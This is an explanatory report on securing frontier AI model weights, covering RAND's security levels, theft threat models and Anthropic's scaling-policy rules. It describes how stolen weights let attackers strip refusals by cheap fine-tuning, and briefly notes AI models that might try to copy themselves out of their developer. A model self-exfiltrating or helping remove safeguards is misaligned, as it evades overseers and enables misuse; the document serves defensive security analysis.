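# Judging whether model-weight security is good enough to launch a frontier AI model

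## Why would stolen model weights matter to a launch decision?

Model-weight security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models, the most capable of their time, on their own guarded systems and sell access over the internet. Since 2023, several developers have also published policies that make weight security a factor in deciding whether to train, use or release a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Under such a policy, someone at the company must judge whether the protection is sufficient for the model in question. Companies need this security readiness judgment, as well as the more familiar judgment that the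 product itself is safe to offer, because of what a thief could do with a copy.

### What a thief would hold

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), or more than 150,000 words per dollar. Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, to run the model, and they may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model.

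A commercial model's weights are stored in more places than the single file in the developer's lab that the same paper describes. The large clusters of processors used for training save snapshots of the model as they run. Serving customers also requires copies on inference servers, the machines that compute the answers, which may be in several cloud regions and in data centres owned by other companies. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in the memory of inference machines, notes that training clusters tend to be uniform, purpose-built and tightly controlled, while inference runs across a broad mix of deployments. Customers also expect the service to be online, which, as RAND observed, limits how far a developer can isolate the machines. The size of the weights helps the defender, since a file that runs to terabytes is hard to move out unnoticed.

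Most of what makes a public AI product safe is not in the weights file. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the layers of protection around one Claude model. Classifiers, which are separate models, check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. Slower monitoring covers past conversations. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the defences, the company aims to reinforce the classifiers within days to weeks. It can also close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts a 2026 case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could see the misuse because the model ran on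 a system it controlled.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers. The developer can't ban the thief's account or fix the stolen copy. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, and the thief can remove those by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues removed safety training with roughly one hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Zhan and colleagues also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can stop that kind of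 attack by shutting down the service, which wouldn't work against someone who already has the weights.

The Llama experiments used a model that is now old. Developers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little sign of success. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", the field's word for a model with its refusals removed.

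### One finding, two questions

Developers set out how they will respond to dangerous capabilities in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, many of the frameworks are based on "if-then commitments", under which the developer applies stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

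Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a person with an undergraduate science education through making a biological weapon. One of Anthropic's thresholds describes roughly this case: a model that could "significantly assist" people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer needs to know whether such a person could get this help by signing up for the public product, so it has testers attack the classifiers and checks how quickly it can find and fix a breach. It also needs to know whether a criminal or terrorist group could steal the model's weights. Testing the product can't answer that question, which requires evidence about networks, staff devices, access rights and the premises of cloud companies.

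The biological example shows why theft would be the worse of the two failures. The specialists Anthropic consulted expected that someone trying to make a weapon would need help over a long period and many exchanges. Each exchange on the public product gives the developer another chance to notice, but a stolen copy gives it none. Anthropic said it concentrated on the weights because of this unhindered access.

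Strong product safeguards cannot make up for poor weight security, or vice versa. A model with excellent classifiers may be stored on a badly guarded server. Product safety also depends partly on weight security, because the developer tests its product on the assumption that outsiders have no copy of the weights. Anthropic acknowledged in a note to its own deployment standard that if outsiders have the weights, its adversarial tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass, since fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards.

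For this reason, frameworks pair deployment safeguards with security safeguards. Anthropic combines measures against misuse with controls against theft, and its ASL-3 Security Standard requires it to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. OpenAI's framework calls for both kinds of safeguard once a model reaches its "High" level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies and scores containment, its word for security, separately from deployment. One developer it graded promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers but got no marks for a quantitative security threshold because it had set none. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. RAND's five-step scale of weight security provides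 benchmarks that match defences to classes of attacker, but it doesn't give a probability of theft either. Whether security is good enough therefore remains a matter of judgment.

Two groups inside a developer supply most of the material for that judgment. A risk unit assesses catastrophic risk and prepares the case the company uses to decide whether to launch. A security engineering team builds, runs and tests the controls that protect the weights.

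### The timing problem

Model weights need protection from the day they exist, while classifiers and account checks aren't needed until outsiders can use the model. *Certified Safe* points out that a thief can take a model that the developer has trained but not yet put to use. A security check that happens only at public release leaves training, testing and internal use uncovered.

Copies from before launch can be more dangerous than the finished product because some lack the usual safeguards, so a thief would have no refusals to remove. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that "helpful only" snapshots of this kind existed alongside the standard model during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used one legitimately, to test how far the model helps people with virology protocols.

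A developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and it can't do that until the model is at least partly trained. By the time the results show that the weights need strong protection, they have already been on a cluster for a while. Anthropic has said that the assessment takes longer as models come closer to its thresholds. Strong security also can't be put in place the day the results arrive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. So the developer has to forecast which model will cross a threshold and prepare for it, though the forecast may be wrong in either direction. An unnecessary upgrade costs money and slows down researchers, while a late one leaves the weights exposed to a theft that can't be undone.

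Several rules reflect this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", which gives the companies a lot of discretion. *Certified Safe* goes further, arguing that a government should approve frontier models before training begins, partly to guard against theft.

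A security check at launch is still necessary because launching a model copies its weights from a controlled training cluster to many inference servers, and controls that were sufficient for the cluster may not be sufficient for the servers. A developer that finds its security inadequate and cancels the launch limits the number of copies, but the existing weights can still be stolen, even if it also pauses further development. Only deleting the weights would prevent that, and frameworks differ on whether they include that step.

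### Limits of the argument

The most common objection is that a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. RAND accepted the extreme case, in which securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value because its developer has made it public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same test applies to a theft.

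The strength of the objection depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Later evidence also points to a narrow gap. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some closed frontier models in certain categories, CBS News reported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and credited them with "near-frontier performance". But Moonshot was describing its own product, and the committee was explaining why businesses adopt these models. Neither claim establishes that a freely available model can help a novice make a weapon as well as the newest closed model can, which is the comparison that matters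 for a threshold.

The objection also assumes that the two models are equally capable, but a launch decision usually concerns a model that is ahead of those available to download. Until a comparable model is released, theft would spread an ability that the public does not otherwise have. Protecting the weights delays that, perhaps by less than a year for any one model. A stolen model may also lack precautions that a careful open release includes. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these did not reach its high capability thresholds. Theft bypasses this kind of pre-release test. Small increases in risk also add up, so a developer that dismisses each theft as marginal could contribute to a large total.

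Open releases will probably continue. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban them. Each release of a strong open model shortens how long a closed developer's security matters to public safety, though the developer still has commercial reasons to guard its weights.

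Others can also gain a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of techniques and design know-how, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them in a few places. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers to capabilities extracted from American models. Such extraction typically involves training on a model's answers, which requires no access to its weights.

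The case for weight security rests mainly on reasoning about what a thief could do, because the public record of thefts is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true, because a leak need not involve a break-in, and a company may not know about a theft or may not disclose it.

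What a thief would do with the weights depends on who the thief is. A rival company might sell the model's services cheaply, which would hurt the developer more than the public. A 2026 Reuters report by Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, describes letters in which the US congressman Ro Khanna distinguished two other cases. He thought theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. The novice with a biological weapon is an example of the non-state threat. A state with its own scientists gains much less from help pitched at beginners. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 when it excluded the most capable state attackers from its standard, on the ground that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning holds only while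 the state keeps the copy to itself. In the scenario of *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, the thief strips out the safeguards and redistributes the model at scale, which would give the novice access to it too.

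## What do RAND's security levels measure?

How well a developer must guard its model weights depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Defences that defeat a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a class of attacker. By then, developers had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models, but their policies contained no concrete plans for providing it. Without a shared reference, organisations could reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate protection, and the public would also suffer if one of them was wrong.

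### Building the scale

RAND based the scale mainly on the opinions of 32 experts it interviewed. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national-security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff knew the systems best, but they also had an interest in how strict the scale would be, because it would be used to grade their employers' security. RAND checked and supplemented the interviews with academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

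Nevo and colleagues began by sorting attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a ceiling on the people, time and money spent on a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority attacks |
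| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state resources | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

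The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one of them. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company's promise to keep out "states" is therefore vague unless it specifies how much effort the state would make. OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and crime syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped the two because defending against each costs about the same, though it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

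The researchers then compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual forms of access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing or pressuring staff. The researchers included most routes because they found evidence that someone had used them against a real system. They included a few others because several experts vouched for them, or because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge.

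The study scores each combination of route and attacker from 1 to 5, based on the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a score of 5 means more than 80%, and the scores in between each cover a 20-point band. In the human intelligence category, for example, scores rise from 1 on all five routes for OC1 and OC2 attackers to 5 on all five for OC5 attackers.

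The numbers in the table are for an attack on an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and success means only that the attacker gets nearer to the weights. They also cover only one attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The table therefore doesn't give the probability of theft from a company at SL3.

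RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. They are not strict averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but they disagreed about what capable states can do and about physical, human and supply-chain attacks. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was highly uncertain. The study is inconsistent about how many routes are open to states but not to weaker attackers. Nevo and colleagues give eight in the main text and about a dozen in the summary, but the scores in their table yield nine. They also warn that the scores may understate the threat, since the most advanced operations rarely become public.

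Finally, the researchers assigned security measures to levels. They generally put a measure against a given route in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route. This rule does not require SL3 to close a route on which a criminal group has up to a one-in-five chance of success. They then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and the need for backups when one fails.

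### The five levels

Each level is defined by the attacker a system should defeat. It also has a benchmark, which lists the measures that the researchers estimated to be the minimum for defeating that attacker. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises.

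A system at SL1 can probably stop amateur attackers (OC1). Staff log in with more than one proof of identity, each account has only the permissions it needs, and the company reviews its own security. A company gets much of this by using a modern cloud service.

A system at SL2 should probably stop most professional opportunists (OC2), who try many targets or put moderate effort into one. The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, stores encryption keys in a dedicated management system, and brings in outside reviewers. The aim is to apply ordinary security measures everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND described them as one of the biggest risks at this level.

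SL3 is meant to protect against insiders and cybercrime syndicates (OC3). Authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An elite outside team tests the defences by attacking them, with access to the company's designs and code. The company assumes some attackers will already be inside its systems, so it needs two independent layers of security.

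SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states and comparable institutions (OC4). These attackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the developer no longer relies on software alone at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Confidential computing, where available, protects the weights while a processor is using them. The number of independent security layers rises to four. The security team also needs the authority to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security.

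SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Except for production use, the developer stores its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Nobody enters the storage area unsupervised. The weights have eight independent layers of security, and their protection matches what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

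The definitions offer less assurance at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its own. Experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, while at SL3 some wanted slightly stricter requirements and others slightly looser ones. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basic matters, including how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting output rates. Some called this an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to that work.

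### Benchmarks without a pass mark

RAND's security levels have no inspector, test protocol or minimum score. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. In a separate study of how high-risk industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, RAND found that a working regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, a way of verifying compliance, and enforcement. Of these, the 2024 benchmarks amount only to a draft of the security requirements.

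RAND's security levels also don't specify which level a given model needs. According to Nevo and colleagues, that depends on what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. A company can therefore report its RAND level accurately even if that level is too low for the model it is about to launch.

A company still has much to judge after it has chosen its level. Suppose a developer has adopted every measure at SL1 and SL2 and all but one of the roughly forty that RAND lists for SL3. A team that studies the model's inner workings still opens the weights file directly, without the copy-resistant software. Twelve people have this access. Two of them must approve each session, an alarm flags large transfers, and the company runs an insider-threat programme.

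One assessor reads the benchmark literally and puts the developer at SL2, even though its security goes far beyond that level, because the missing measure is one of the main protections against insiders and the definition of SL3 expressly covers insiders. Another starts from the definition and considers whether any of the twelve could realistically get a copy out past the approvals and the alarm. If none could, this assessor concludes that the developer has met the goal by other means. RAND partly supports both. It distinguishes a company that falls short of a benchmark from one "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way". But it also warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a single poorly guarded copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

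To settle the matter, the assessors would need facts that are not on the list, such as whether two of the twelve could collude, whether anyone has tried to defeat the alarm, and how long a file of several terabytes would take to move. Testers with an insider's credentials could supply some of the answers. Counting measures doesn't supply them, because the measures differ in importance and the experts never agreed on a ranking. They found it easier to agree on which measures belong at a level than on which matter most. If the developer had lacked only decoy systems for luring intruders, another item on the SL3 list, fewer assessors would probably object, even though the two gaps are equal in a simple count. A claim to be "at SL3" is therefore much more informative when it comes with a list of the missing measures and whatever stands in for them.

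### Extensions of the scale

Researchers have since used the levels as engineering targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to help a system move from SL3 to SL4 by increasing the time a thief needs to smuggle out the weights undetected from minutes or hours to days or years. This target is easier to test than a general claim that a system can stop an intelligence agency, but it covers only one part of SL4.

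*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed addition to the scale and covers its top level, SL5. It is a first draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. About 100 technical specialists take part, including engineers from frontier AI companies. The named contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though this does not imply that they endorse the text. The group wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

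The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use, so it lists only what SL5 would add or change. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. In the proposed design, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones inside a network with no outside connection. Physical limits on bandwidth at the edge of each enclave should prevent a thief from moving the weights out even if every other control fails. Because of these limits, the developer would also have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

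RAND's 2024 study concerned the confidentiality of weights. The new draft also addresses sabotage and loss of access, and it extends protection to research software and to the data that goes into and comes out of a model. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company as a kind of insider threat, though this version has no measures specific to them.

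Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft borrows US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but even at the highest security level it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. This matters for judging readiness because the developer would be approving its own facility.

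A network with no outside connection can't serve the public over the internet, so the draft suits a company that uses its best models internally. The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* instead presents a design for running trained models for users at SL5. The design relies on purpose-built sites with one-way data links and formally verified components. Its drawbacks are fixed software and limited connectivity.

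Another extension applies the scale to insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI models. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five classes of attacker. They drew on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts. Their list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to insights, including the risk from former employees. The list also drops some of the original 38 vectors and adds variants of others.

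The main principle is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and divides the company's network. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may have to restrict remote work, travel and ordinary conversation between researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the levels of the original scale WSL1 through WSL5, for weights, because a company might reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its techniques, say WSL4 with ISL2. A developer that announces a "security level" therefore needs to say which of the two it protects.

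### Objections to graded levels

The levels may go out of date quickly. Nevo and colleagues flagged seven of their 38 attack routes as liable to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI. The attacker classes could also become outdated, because they are defined by numbers of people and dollars. If AI tools let one competent hacker do the work of ten, an operation costing $10,000 could achieve what the study priced at up to $1 million, and a developer could slip from SL3 to SL2 without changing its defenses. Nevo warned in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources.

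RAND defines the levels by attackers rather than products, so experts can update the measures without changing what "stops a crime syndicate" means. RAND expected to make such corrections, but revision has been uneven. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 attacker definitions with the same budgets, and the SL5 draft covers only the top level. Neither document aims to rewrite the measures for weights at SL1 to SL4. Anyone who relies on SL3 today should therefore check that its measures still stop the attackers they were chosen for.

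Lists of measures also encourage box-ticking. RAND acknowledged that a framework with too many prescriptions can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs, but argued that a very flexible one can let a company follow the instructions and remain insecure. The benchmarks include some protection against empty compliance. Outside review begins at SL2, and at SL4 the company has to attempt to steal its own weights. These exercises test whether the defences work, if the testers are skilled and unrestricted. The list is most useful for exposing large shortfalls, and Nevo has since used the levels to criticise companies' public plans. Meeting every benchmark is much weaker evidence that a company is secure.

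Some of RAND's interviewees doubted the top of the scale. A few claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 benchmark sufficient against every attacker. The first view has some historical support, since intruders have got into US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Nevo agreed that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states when they give the attack high priority. He concluded that the United States should develop the necessary tools now, so that companies or agencies can use them if a model ever needs that much protection. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that the resulting defences would stop such an attack.

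RAND did not promise complete protection, even at SL5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations. A system that stops only weaker attackers still reduces the number of people able to steal the weights. The analysis generally assumes a foreign government working in secret, so it mostly leaves out governments that act against companies in their own country. RAND noted that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power at home will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the levels imply.

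## Which rules tie security to training and launch?

RAND's levels describe how strong a defence is, but not which models need it or by when. Developers specify that in their safety frameworks, and some also say what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the security is ready. Anthropic published an early rule of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own rules, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since added legal duties. The rules vary in how precisely they describe the required security. Some apply during training, while others matter mainly at release.

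### Anthropic's first version

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) defined a class of models and the precautions for them. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own.

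Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. Theft of a dangerous model is a containment risk. From the start, Anthropic required containment measures, which were mostly about security, to be ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, while safeguards against misuse had to be ready before it deployed one.

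Anthropic's security goal was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and that states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense", which it did not quantify. The goal for non-state attackers excluded about ten groups that have the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic developed the detailed measures in consultation with the researchers who were then writing RAND's study of weight security.

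Anthropic also accounted for theft in its definition of an ASL-3 model. A model qualified if further work could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. Training the model to refuse did not affect the classification, because a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals within that budget.

Because a model's abilities show up only during training, Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better techniques) had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering them could then train to four times that effective compute before the next round of tests, when it would still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the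 dangerous level.

This arithmetic works only if the developer knows roughly where the dangerous level lies. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not yet make such predictions confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval from three months to six, because Anthropic judged that rushing made the tests worse.

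If a test triggered, what followed depended on the state of security. With sufficient containment measures already built, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Without them, it would pause training and analyse the risk, which could lead to several outcomes:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the dangerous level, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
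- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the company had put the containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the weights at once. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether to delete them.
- If customers were already using a model whose abilities the company had underestimated, it would stop deployment to new customers and look for risks serious enough to count as an emergency.

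Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary halt if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures.

The first version let Anthropic loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition was not a valid reason to loosen them. The company measured a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's.

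### The safeguards assessment of 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) separated the definitions of model capabilities from the precautions they required. A capability threshold determined when the company had to upgrade its protections, and an ASL standard described the protections required. Security and deployment had separate standards, so a capability could require stronger security alone. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons needed both ASL-3 standards. A model that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress, needed at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic expected such a model to need stronger security than that, because a state might want to steal it.

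The new version required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they worked with versions of the model that lacked safety training. Doubt about a model's abilities was now enough to trigger the security requirement, even if the model was harmless.

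The ASL-3 Security Standard also took on the form it would keep until 2026. The 2023 policy had included a list of specific measures. Anthropic replaced it with an outcome, being "highly protected" against most attackers, and with four things it had to show:

- **Threat modelling.** The company works out who might attack and by what route, using good practice such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
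- **Security frameworks.** Its controls follow recognised industry standards. They cover access to the weights, the supply chain for software and hardware, and monitoring. Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.
- **Audits.** The company develops plans to audit the programme and report the findings to management.
- **Third-party environments.** It documents how models meet the standard when they run on a partner's systems.

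Read literally, the audit criterion requires only plans. Anthropic wrote that it "expects" them to include independent checks of its threat model, sampling of its controls and attacks by well-known outside testers, but it set no pass mark for any of these. The standard lists RAND's study only as one of several pieces of guidance to follow "where appropriate", so a reader can't derive a RAND level from the text.

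The standard is more precise about which attackers it covers. They are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and the ten or so non-state groups of similar strength. Most of the attackers it covers fall in RAND's first three classes, which would put the goal near SL3.

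Anthropic's changelog describes the new list as a clarification of who is in and out of scope, but the list also weakened the company's commitment. In 2024 Anthropic promised no protection against a state that specifically targeted it, whereas in 2023 it had at least intended to make theft expensive for a state. The earlier promise was vague, so the practical loss may have been small. Anthropic also withdrew a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. It reasoned that models at that level had not reached harmful capabilities.

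Anthropic would now carry out a formal safeguards assessment to decide whether it met the standard. Staff write a Safeguards Report that documents the measures and argues that they are sufficient. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and share it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic has to renew an approval at least once a year. It also promised to commission an outside review roughly every year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, so a company with weak security could still pass.

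Alongside the policy, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake model weights to catch intruders. These plans are much more concrete than the standard, but Anthropic could change any of them without breaking its policy.

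### If a model arrives before the security does

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security before training began. Version 2.0 allowed for Anthropic discovering later that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic could not implement them at once, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, but the policy set no deadline. Version 2.2 kept these rules, so they still applied in May 2025 when Anthropic first adopted the ASL-3 standards for a model.

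Suppose testing shows that a finished model may have crossed the CBRN threshold while security is still at ASL-2. Anthropic could first approve interim measures, which could be faster or simpler than the full standard but had to give the same level of assurance. Its example for security was to store the weights on an isolated network that met ASL-3 and was used for nothing else. This would suit a model awaiting release better than one already serving customers on many machines. For deployment, the company could block certain answers or switch users to a weaker model for sensitive subjects.

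If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would have to delete A's weights. If deployment safeguards failed, it would have to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

Meanwhile, Anthropic might be training a larger model, B. The company promised to monitor B and pause its training once its capabilities were comparable to A's, which it defined as using the same amount of effective compute. Training could resume only when Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that the standard was sufficient for B. Anthropic stated in a note to version 2.2 that meeting the security standard alone was enough to continue training, so weak classifiers could delay a launch without stopping training.

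The limit on training is the firmest part of this procedure because it specifies a measurable quantity and a definite consequence. The interim measures depend far more on judgment, because the procedure gives no test for "the same level of assurance" and the two officers who decide whether the company meets the standard also decide whether a substitute is equivalent.

Version 2.0 also reversed the 2023 position on competitors. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a developer's own rules. Any developer in a race could use the same argument,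 and it makes the security condition depend partly on the least careful company.

### Standards for state attackers

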